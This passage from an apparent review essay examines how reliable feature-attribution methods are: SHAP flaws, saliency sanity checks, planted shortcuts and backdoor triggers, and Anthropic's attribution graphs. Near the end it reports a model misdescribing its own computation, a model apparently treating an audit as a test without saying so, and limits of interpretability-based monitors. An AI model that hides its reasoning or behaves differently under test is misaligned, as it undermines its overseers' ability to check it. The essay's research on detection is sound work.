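To see how common this is, they worked through all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no features that aren't constant, with 16 cases for each function. They report mostly the share of functions with at least one bad case. The share of all cases, which follows from their counts, is much lower:

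| Problem | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | about 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | about 10% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | about 4% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.9% | about 0.2% |

These figures count every possible function equally, and most of those functions look nothing like a model that someone would train. They show that the problem isn't a one-off, but not how often a lender or a hospital would encounter it. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports misleading scores for several of the standard test functions it covers, including a six-input multiplexer. The scores did better on a parity function, where only one feature was irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023)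 proves that the misranking can occur for functions with any number of yes-or-no features.

A newer example is simpler and, I think, more damaging. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, consider a regression tree with two features:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When both features are 1, the prediction is 1 because x1 is 1, and changing x2 has no effect. With all four inputs equally likely, the average output is 0.75. If x1 comes first, it raises the average from 0.75 to 1, a contribution of 0.25. If x2 comes first, it raises the average to 1.25, and x1 then lowers it to 1, a contribution of −0.25. x1's two contributions average to 0, so it scores 0. x2 contributes 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it scores 0.25. All the credit therefore goes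 to x2, even though changing it would not affect this prediction.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the obvious defence of Shapley values, that they measure something different from relevance. It replies that it is hard to see what the scores could mean that wouldn't mislead people. It also cites Štrumbelj and Kononenko's earlier claim that a feature with no influence on a prediction gets a contribution of 0.

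That reply is only partly right. The scores are meaningful: they measure how much the expected output moves, on average, as someone learns the features one by one. The examples are also consistent with the mathematical property behind the promise, which covers only features that never change the expected output, whatever else is known. In the regression tree, x2 does change it when x1 is unknown. But almost nobody who reads "no influence on the prediction" would guess this meaning, and the scores for that tree would be useless to a person who wants to know what her result depended on.

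Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function rather than the Shapley formula, and propose a value function based on whether fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction. If a set is worth 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, x1 in the regression tree scores 1 and x2 scores 0, as they should. But the standard logical definition requires the guarantee to hold over every possible combination of values, so an impossible record, such as a pregnant man, could make a feature relevant, much as such records distort marginal SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues also discuss a version that uses only a sample of the model's behaviour, which avoids this problem but gives a weaker guarantee.

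### The case for models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against trying to repair explanations. In her view, an explanation that was completely faithful to a model would be the model, and nobody would need the original, so every explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the person affected doesn't know whether her case is one of them.

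Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that never uses race can produce the same pattern. Rudin argues that one model can closely match another's predictions while using different features.

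The alternative is a model whose form is so restricted that people can follow it. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules, produced this one from data on Broward County in Florida:

- If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
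- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, and its error rates are similar to the rule list's on the same data. An evaluator can read the rule list and see that it uses sex in one place, where it treats a 19-year-old man with no record differently from a 19-year-old woman with no record. An attribution is not needed to establish this and would not make it clearer. Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If each of 130 inputs had a 1% chance of a typing error, more than half of all COMPAS forms would contain at least one.

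The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for tables of meaningful features, where simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once the data is carefully prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data. Rudin therefore proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well readable models did on the same task.

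The weaker rule seems hard to oppose. It takes little effort to follow, and it replaces an argument about explanations with a comparison of accuracy that an evaluator can check. It is less useful for images and free text. Rudin reports some success in making vision models partly interpretable, but no model as short as a three-rule list.

The argument that every explanation must be wrong is weaker. It works against methods such as LIME that replace the model with a simpler copy, but not against permutation importance, which is a summary. A summary, such as a population's average income, can leave out a lot and still be exactly right. Rudin nearly accepts this by suggesting that people call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which is close to Bordt and colleagues' position.

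Evaluators can also draw wrong conclusions about the world from a readable model. The model x1 − x2 from the discussion of suppressors is easy to read, but an evaluator could still wrongly conclude from it that x2 is associated with the outcome, or make a false causal claim. Reading a model establishes only what the model does, which is one of the four kinds of claim.

### How far the impossibility results reach

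Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns the worst model in a rich class, so it doesn't show that scores are useless for a typical model. The model in the proof, which returns x above zero and −7x below it, would make terrible predictions for negative x unless the outcome behaved that way, so a developer who cares about accuracy would be unlikely to end up with it. But the U-shaped curve at the start of this section could be perfectly accurate and still have a misleading score.

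The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because changing a linear model's predictions far from the case also changes them nearby. If an evaluator knows that a model is linear, that it predicts 0 at x = 1, and that the SHAP score there is −1/3, she can work out that the model must be (1 − x)/3. This inference depends on the model being linear. If the model is actually x² − x, the same reasoning gives her the wrong slope.

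Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a general theory in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the functions the model could be, given what the evaluator already knows, and keep those that match the model's prediction for the case. From these, they keep only the functions that would also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step makes the set less complex, meaning that its functions are less able to fit labels assigned by coin flips.

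By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general, but informative if the evaluator knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients are informative about linear functions, but not if the function may also have tiny, steep wiggles, because the slope at a single point then reflects only the wiggle. Günther and colleagues' proof changes the model only in a tiny region around the case, whereas the earlier proof by Bilodeau and colleagues leaves the model unchanged near the case and changes it far away.

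Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single predictions are meaningless unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a region around the case. The second condition is useful because an evaluator can test it. But "meaningless" goes too far. An exact, non-zero marginal SHAP value for postcode refutes a lender's claim that its model ignores postcodes, however complicated the model is. An auditor checking that claim cares only about ruling out the functions that ignore postcode. Günther and colleagues' measure doesn't capture this, because those functions are such a small part of the whole set that removing them doesn't make the set any less complex.

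Others have tried to fix SHAP by choosing the baseline more carefully. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes a version whose baseline gives the scores a counterfactual meaning, so that they concern how the input would have to change to get a different decision. It also adds to each score an indication of which direction of change would help. This addition supports the sceptics' point, since the scores don't show the direction on their own.

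A baseline very close to the case avoids the problem because it violates the theorem's second assumption. For x² − x at x = 1, a baseline of 0.9 gives a score of 0.09, which has the right sign. But that score is just the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0.9, so the attribution method is now little more than a direct test of the model.

Whether the worst case matters also depends on who chose the model. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) reports on a talk that separated cooperative uses of explanations from adversarial ones. An engineer debugging her own model wants an accurate explanation and has no reason to pick a model that defeats the method. Even Rudin accepts that explanations can help with debugging. Researchers found that a network for reading X-rays was using the word "portable", which marked the type of machine on some images, and Rudin says an explanation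 would have exposed this just as a readable model would. A company explaining why it refused a loan, however, has little motive to give the real reason, since applicants could use it to get the decision changed. An evaluator outside the company is usually in the adversarial situation, so they should take the worst case more seriously.

A different impossibility result applies to rankings when predictors are strongly correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across retraining, and put every pair of predictors in order. (They call this last property completeness, but it doesn't mean that attributions add up to the prediction.) If two predictors carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first and another a model that relies on the second,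 so a ranking that never changes must be wrong about one of the models. Averaging the scores over many retrained models gives a stable answer, but it reports the two predictors as tied. The tie is a loss only to someone who needs to know which predictor ranks higher, and the data can't determine that in this case.

Some uses of rankings do have a guarantee, but scientists often discard the predictors with the lowest average absolute SHAP values, and the usual way of doing this is unsafe. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show this in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. They construct a function on a ring-shaped cloud of points for which the first feature has a marginal SHAP value of exactly zero at every point in the data, although the output clearly varies with that feature. This is possible because marginal SHAP also runs the model on points off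 the ring, where they chose outputs that bring the feature's SHAP value to zero.

Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the scores, so that the scores cover all combinations of values. A feature whose scores are then zero everywhere has no effect on the model over those combinations, and dropping a feature with a small average score has little effect on the predictions. They prove that this also holds for KernelSHAP, even when it approximates the true SHAP values poorly. However, a feature that affects the output only for combinations that never occur will get a high score, so the scientist may keep a column that she could have dropped.

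## Whether attributions find what a model relies on

The sceptics' theorems show how attributions can go wrong, but give little indication of how often they do in the models people train. Experiments can measure this only if researchers already know what the model relies on, which they don't with ordinary data. A network that recognises birds may be using the background, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out, so a hand-drawn outline of the bird may not match what the network relies on. Researchers therefore erase what a network has learned, plant a flaw in it, or build the data and sometimes the network themselves.

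Most of this work uses images. The attribution gives every pixel a score, and software draws the scores as a heat map over the picture.

### Scrambling the network's weights

The best-known test is now mainly of historical interest. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and redrew the heat map after each step. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that depends on what the network learned should change. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

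Maps of the plain gradient changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map however many layers had random weights. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using a trained network. An engineer who saw a neatly traced bird in such a map might well conclude that the network had recognised it.

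Later work found problems with the randomization test. Integrated Gradients seemed to do badly when its map showed absolute values, because the outline of the bird stayed visible after several groups of layers had been randomized. With the signs kept, the map's correlation with the original dropped to about zero almost immediately, and *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber et al., 2022) reports that other researchers counted this as a pass. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. On those images, guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network.

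The most damaging finding is that pure noise passes with top marks. The test rewards a low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and the usual similarity index contains this factor:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

Here σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances of the scores in matching patches of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have no covariance, so the factor is close to zero and a method that produced them would look highly sensitive to the weights. The noise in gradient maps makes them look more sensitive for the same reason.

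Binder and colleagues also point out that a partly randomised network keeps some of its old behaviour. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after the later layers are randomised. When they covered parts of images and recorded how the prediction changed, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the earlier ranking.

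Sarpong and Commey call randomization checks necessary but not sufficient, and researchers still run them as a supplement, for example in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026). A map that stays the same when every layer is random is poor evidence about what the network learned, but passing the check is only very weak evidence that a map shows what the network learned.

### Planting a shortcut

A more useful experiment trains a network to rely on a known spurious signal and checks whether the attributions reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of children's hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. They pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of one age group, so that a network could predict the group from the tag. They trained other networks on images with a pattern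 of stripes or a blurred background.

They then had to confirm that each network had learned to rely on the tag. They added the tag to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the tagged class. They called a network flawed if more than 85% moved, and sound if fewer than 10% moved for every signal they tried.

The table gives their results for the tag on hand X-rays. The similarity index is 1 for identical maps, and they count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as strong. The ideal map marks only the tag.

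| What they compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed network against sound network, on images without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps mark the tag when the network uses it, but they also mark it, only a little less strongly, when the network ignores it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient reversed this difference, with a similarity of 0.76 for the sound network and 0.71 for the flawed one. So a bright patch over a tag is weak evidence that the network relies on the tag. With the blurred background, the methods struggled even when the researchers knew what to look for.

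Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that the maps give no warning to someone who doesn't know about the tag and sees only ordinary images. The numbers don't fully support this. By their own rule of thumb, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so for three of the methods the flawed network's maps did look different from the sound network's. But an engineer normally has no sound version of her network to compare it with, and a slightly odd map of an untagged hand wouldn't make her think of tags. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

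They also gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Each person rated whether to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some had been told about possible shortcuts. In both groups, the median rating of the flawed model was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps made people slightly more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been told about the shortcuts and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance.

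### Planting a hidden trigger

Someone can also plant a flaw in a model. A trigger, also called a trojan or backdoor, is a feature that makes a model give an output the attacker chose. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. For one of them, they pasted a smiley emoji onto one in every 3,000 training images and relabelled those images as bullfrogs. The trained network then classified 95.8% of test images as bullfrogs when the emoji was added. Planting all 12 triggers lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by only 2.9 percentage points.

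They then ran 16 attribution methods on images that contained pasted triggers, and measured how well each map matched the area the trigger covered. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and sampled Shapley values did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Only occlusion, the crudest method, beat it consistently. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the output changes.

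This measure can slightly underrate the maps. A network might recognise the emoji by its eyes and mouth alone, and a map that marked only those would score lower despite being correct. More importantly, though, the test made the task easier by using images that already contained the trigger. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real bugs may be harder to find.

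### Watermarks that the network ignores

In a well-known success for attributions, researchers saw that heat maps for a horse classifier highlighted a photographer's watermark, then found that the watermark appeared mostly on pictures of horses. *Feature salience* (February 2026) tests whether the heat maps were responsible for this discovery.

Its authors, Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe, took 4,800 photographs of cats and as many of dogs, and made three training sets:

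- **Confounded:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carry a translucent watermark, so the watermark helps to tell them apart.
- **Balanced:** half of each carry it, so it carries no information about the animal.
- **No watermark:** none carry it.

The confounded networks learned the shortcut. Given a random dog image and a random cat image, they ranked the two correctly 92% of the time when the test images had the same pattern of watermarks as the training images, but only 79% of the time when cats and dogs were equally likely to have a watermark. The balanced networks scored about 89% on every test set.

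For each heat map, they then calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{average absolute score inside the watermarked area}}{\text{average absolute score over the whole image}}$$

If attributions reveal what a network has learned, this ratio should be much higher for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones, but it hardly differed. The ratio was around 2 for test images with a watermark and around 1 for those without, whichever way the network had been trained. Across the five attribution methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, while the choice of training set, confounded or balanced, explained 2% or 3%. The highest ratios came from networks that had never seen a watermark in training. An edge detector that ignores the network gave a similar pattern.

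They repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 1 stood for dark and 0 for bright. The pictures were the same and the networks were just as accurate, but Integrated Gradients now tended to give the watermark less importance instead of more. This is probably because its formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel's value and a baseline, which is usually zero. A bright pixel stored as 1 differs from that baseline, but the same pixel stored as 0 equals it and gets zero attribution, however the network uses it.

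The title *Feature salience – not task-informativeness – drives machine learning model explanations* slightly overstates the paper's results. The networks that had never seen a watermark scored 90%, but only 85% on the confounded images. The watermark was therefore changing their output, and a map that gave it some importance may have been right about the function. A balanced network could also be using the watermark as a suppressor variable. The study also dropped the signs of the attribution scores, which had already changed the verdict on Integrated Gradients in the earlier test, and used one type of network with default settings.

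The study refutes the inference from "the map highlights the watermark" to "the network learned the watermark as a shortcut", which is the inference that made the horse classifier famous.

### Benchmarks on tables, images and text

The right answer in a benchmark can describe either how the researchers generated the data or how the trained model behaves. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) separate the two in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. Answers based on how the data were generated are easier to obtain. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses tables with 20 predictors, of which 15 are pure noise in the simplest case, and calculates the true attributions from the formula that produced the outcome. But a network trained on such a table may rely on some of the noise, and the benchmark would then mark an attribution method wrong for correctly reporting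 this.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by using small networks written by hand, so that what each one does is known exactly. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour. In one, a predictor matters because its value is zero, as a heart rate of zero would matter to a doctor. Any method that multiplies by the distance from a baseline of zero will give that predictor no credit. In another, some predictors add the same amount to the raw score of every class. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, so those predictors should get no credit, but software that attributes the raw class score instead of the probability will give them some. While running the benchmark, Lee and colleagues found a discrepancy in how a popular attribution library implements its methods, which is a good reason to test software on cases with known answers before trusting it on others.

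Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the right answer by changing the input of a trained model and recording what happens to the output. They compare each method's scores with that answer, and a similarity of 1 is perfect:

| Method | Table with three predictors | Bird silhouettes | Time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 | 0.38 | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | 0.38 | not tested |
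| Kernel SHAP | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| RISE (hides random parts of the input) | not tested | 0.34 | 0.52 |

The benchmark nearly guarantees the gradient's strong result in the first column. For tabular data, it defines the right answer as the change in the output when a predictor drops by one step of 0.01, which is close to the definition of a slope. Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients instead compare the case with a baseline of zero. The outcome here depends on a weighted sum of sines that flattens out as each predictor approaches 1. Near that point, one small step down changes the sum very little, while a drop to zero changes it a lot. A method that rates the predictor as important there is therefore wrong by the benchmark's standard, even though its rating is correct for a comparison with zero.

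The bird silhouettes are a fairer test. Each bird has six parts, such as a beak and a tail, and the right answer for each part is how much the output changes when that part is removed. No method scored above 0.38, and the results varied so much from image to image that the small differences between methods mean little. LIME and Kernel SHAP separated the bird from the background well but were poor at identifying which part of the bird mattered. The time series are outlines of the birds, converted to sequences of up to 1,251 points. Kernel SHAP treated each point as a separate predictor and used a very small set of baseline cases, so its score of 0.01 probably reflects that set-up as much as it reflects Shapley values.

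Researchers can easily plant a shortcut in text by swapping one word for another. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. In about 0.3% of the training reviews, they inserted an actor's name that always appeared with the same verdict. On positive reviews, the model's accuracy was 84% with the original names and 54% with the name it had learned to associate with bad reviews. On negative reviews, the misleading name cut accuracy from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained the inserted names, the model misjudged every review with a misleading name. Eshuijs and colleagues note that earlier tests of whether attributions find such words varied in their results, depending on the type of shortcut and the method's settings.

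Attribution scores for a language model's internal features can also be high for the wrong reason. *LLM Forensics* (2026) scores the internal features of a model with a planted trigger that makes it switch to French. Some features in the late layers can score highly because they help produce French words, even though changing them doesn't control the trigger. The researchers therefore use attribution only alongside experiments that switch features off or strengthen them.

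### Flaws that someone suspects and flaws that nobody does

An exact, non-zero marginal SHAP value still proves that the model uses that predictor, and occlusion does much the same for a region of an image. Claims about how much the model relies on a feature, or about why a region is highlighted, have held up much less well in these tests.

An evaluator who suspects a particular flaw rarely needs an attribution. The researchers who planted the hospital tag identified the flawed networks without heat maps, by adding the tag to images and counting how many predictions changed. The film-review experiment did the same with names. A hospital could run this test in an afternoon with a few hundred of its own X-rays, and a result such as "the tag changes 87% of diagnoses" is much easier to act on than a heat map. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments also support this approach, since repeated runs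 on altered inputs beat many of the elaborate methods. If someone does use a heat map to check for a suspected flaw, Adebayo and colleagues advise drawing it for images that contain the suspected signal and for the class the signal should favour.

Attributions would be most valuable for finding flaws nobody suspects, but this is where the evidence for them is weakest. The prospects are better for tables than for images. A table's columns have names and are usually few enough to read through, and a ranking covers all of them, so a column nobody had thought about can appear near the top. An attribution map for an image marks a place without naming a feature such as "hospital tag", so someone has to guess what about that place matters. Some features, such as a blurred background, may not be in any one place that a reader would notice.

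Even for tables, an attribution can reveal only what the data contain. Suppose a loan model ignores the requested amount, except that it approves anyone who asks for exactly $7,777. If no applicant in the audit file asked for that sum, shuffling the column never produces it, so the amount has a permutation importance of zero. Marginal SHAP also gives it zero for every applicant, and a partial dependence plot over the amounts in the file is flat. The model's accuracy looks normal too because, as *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) explains for text classifiers, a validation set without the trigger can't reveal it.

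Tools that search for the trigger are a better idea than methods that need it to appear in an input, but they aren't reliable yet either. Casper and colleagues tested nine tools that generate or search for images to provoke a given output, and asked 1,000 people to use them to pick the true trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and even with the best single tool, fewer than half of the people chose correctly. Clean attributions can't rule out a hidden trigger in a model from an untrusted source, no matter how many methods agree.

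## Whether attributions show a mechanism

The experiments with hospital tags and watermarks tested which inputs a model relies on. People who read attributions often go further and explain how the model reaches its answer, or how the predictor acts in the world. Both explanations are mechanistic claims, but they need different evidence. Suppose a network predicts whether a tumour will spread, and one gene has a high SHAP value. That value supports neither the claim that the network compares this gene with a second one nor the claim that the gene helps the tumour spread by loosening the bonds between cells. The first claim is about the network's computation, and someone could check it without studying patients. The second is about biology, and it could be true even if the network were useless.

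### Same answers, different steps

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the first kind of mechanism. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, with the network's parameters as the machine code.

Scores on the inputs can't show which steps a model took, because different steps can produce the same answers. For example, two programs could each name the capital of the state containing a given city, covering only Dallas, Houston, Oakland and Fresno. One program stores four pairs, such as Dallas and Austin. The other stores the state for each city and the capital for each state, and looks up the state, then the capital. Both return the same answer for every city, so their scores are identical, as they were for the two ways of writing x1 + x2 + x1·x2.

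An engineer can see the difference by trying to change an intermediate result. If she replaces "Texas" with "California" after the second version's first lookup, entering "Dallas" returns Sacramento. She can't do this to the first version because it never represents a state.

Knowing the steps a language model takes is useful to an evaluator mainly because she can't test every prompt. A correct account of those steps would give her a reason to expect certain behaviour on prompts that nobody has tried. Passing the weight-randomisation check doesn't give her such a reason, because it shows at most that an attribution map depends on what the network learned.

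### Attribution graphs

Researchers can also attribute an output to a network's internal parts, such as its neurons, the small units that each add up their inputs and apply a simple nonlinear rule. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the internal quantities people can interpret are usually combinations of a great many neurons. So a diagram that follows every neuron involved becomes unmanageably large.

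Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a way around this problem in 2025. Its researchers build an attribution graph, which is a diagram of how parts of the network contributed to one answer:

1. Train a replacement for the network's neurons. It has many more units, but only a few are active at a time, and each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. (The researchers call these units features, although they aren't inputs.)
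2. Run the original model on one prompt. Record how much information each word drew from the earlier words, which is called the attention pattern, and keep that pattern fixed.
3. Wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's, add the difference back as an error term. The replacement then matches the original exactly on this prompt.
4. Score the link between two units as the activity of the first times the strength of its connection to the second.
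5. Remove the parts that contribute little to the answer, then group and label the remaining units by hand.

With the attention pattern fixed, the scores of the links into a unit add up to its total input, apart from a constant, much as SHAP values add up to a prediction. A Texas unit with an input of 10 might receive 6 from a Dallas unit, 3 from the word "state" and 1 from the error term. The graph doesn't explain the error term's contribution. It also doesn't explain why the model attended to the word "Dallas", because it takes the attention pattern as given.

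In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model appeared to use both procedures described above at once.

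They then tested this in the original model by replacing the activity of the Texas units with activity that represented California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. A model that only stored pairs of cities and capitals would not have done this, so the test is good evidence that the intermediate step exists. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came through that step rather than the direct link.

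Such tests can also mislead if the change is too large, because forcing a group of units to be several times more active than usual may put the network in a state that no real prompt produces. A sensible control is to change unrelated units by the same amount and check that the answer stays the same.

Attribution graphs can also contradict a model's own explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it used two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. Auditors should therefore not treat a language model's explanation of its reasoning as evidence of how the model computed the answer.

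The published attribution graphs are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic also acknowledged that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short and simple prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artifacts of the tools. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a person a few hours. An evaluator who receives an impressive graph should ask how many prompts the researchers tried before they found it.

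### From one prompt to the whole model

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, distinguish this from understanding the model more broadly. They say they turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid one obstacle to that broader goal, which is that a network has to fit a huge number of connections into limited space, so some of them are probably noise that the network tolerates.

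A model's largest connections can be misleading about its mechanism. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a single-layer model small enough for the researchers to write out every connection between its parts. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by adding "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any possible next piece of text leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

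The researchers measured two properties of each connection. Its effectiveness is how much the model's predictions change when the connection is removed, and its helpfulness is how much worse they get. The connection to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN", because other parts of the model outweighed it. Its small effect made predictions worse. Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of connections barely affected accuracy.

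This doesn't leave a simple program, however. Writing out the connections turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million, and the helpful connections alone outnumbered the original parameters. Some of the rest are confusing even when their effects are real. One unit responds to line breaks, but its largest positive connections come from positions in the text. A second path carries position information that nearly cancels these connections, so the two together add a roughly constant amount. Looking only at the largest connections would wrongly suggest that the unit keeps track of position. The cancellation resembles the model x1 − x2, in which two predictors look important separately although they cancel out.

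### Where the research stands in late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer mainly aims for a complete mechanistic account of models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that such an account has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what the models write may miss more. Another is that Anthropic has had to investigate harmful actions by its own models, and those investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model at the time. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

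Some newer tools translate internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a list of internal numbers in words and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description, rewarding the pair for accurate reconstruction. The training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so they checked their case studies with independent methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped them find cases where the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it did.

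These descriptions are easier to read than a graph, but they indicate only what information is present at some point in the network, not the steps that produced it or how later layers use it. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but they aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Earlier researchers mostly studied which inputs activate a neuron, and found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead studied what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron in an open language model adds "John" both in a prompt about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated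 concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The inputs that activate a neuron are associated with it, but its role in the answer depends on its effect on the output. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. If they are right, researchers could draw graphs from a model's own neurons without replacing them, which would avoid the error that replacement introduces.

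Readable neurons may not give a complete account of a model. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind points out that a harmless-looking neuron could have a harmful role in combination with another. This seems right to me, and it applies to attribution graphs too. Finding a step on one prompt can support a claim that the model does something, but it is weak evidence that the model never does something else.

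### What a gene does, and what the experiment does

The second kind of mechanism is in the world, and a perfect diagram of the network would not establish it. Raskutti and colleagues discuss an example from genetics in which biologists turn down one gene at a time in many cells and record how active the other genes become. The biologists then train a model to predict this response based on which gene they turned down, hoping to learn how genes regulate one another.

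The trouble is that disturbing a cell can change its gene activity whichever gene the biologists choose. Suppose that the procedure itself raises the activity of some measured gene by 10, and that the specific effects of three genes, P, Q and R, are small. A quarter of the cells belong to each row:

| Cells | Actual activity | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0 | 0 |
| P turned down | 9 | 10 |
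| Q turned down | 10 | 10 |
| R turned down | 11 | 10 |

The model's mean squared error is 0.5, while always predicting the average, 7.5, gives an error of 19.25. The model therefore explains about 97% of the variation, although it has learned nothing about any particular gene. Raskutti and colleagues write this as:

$$I(D;\, f(G)) > 0 \quad\text{while}\quad I(G;\, f(G)\mid D=1) = 0$$

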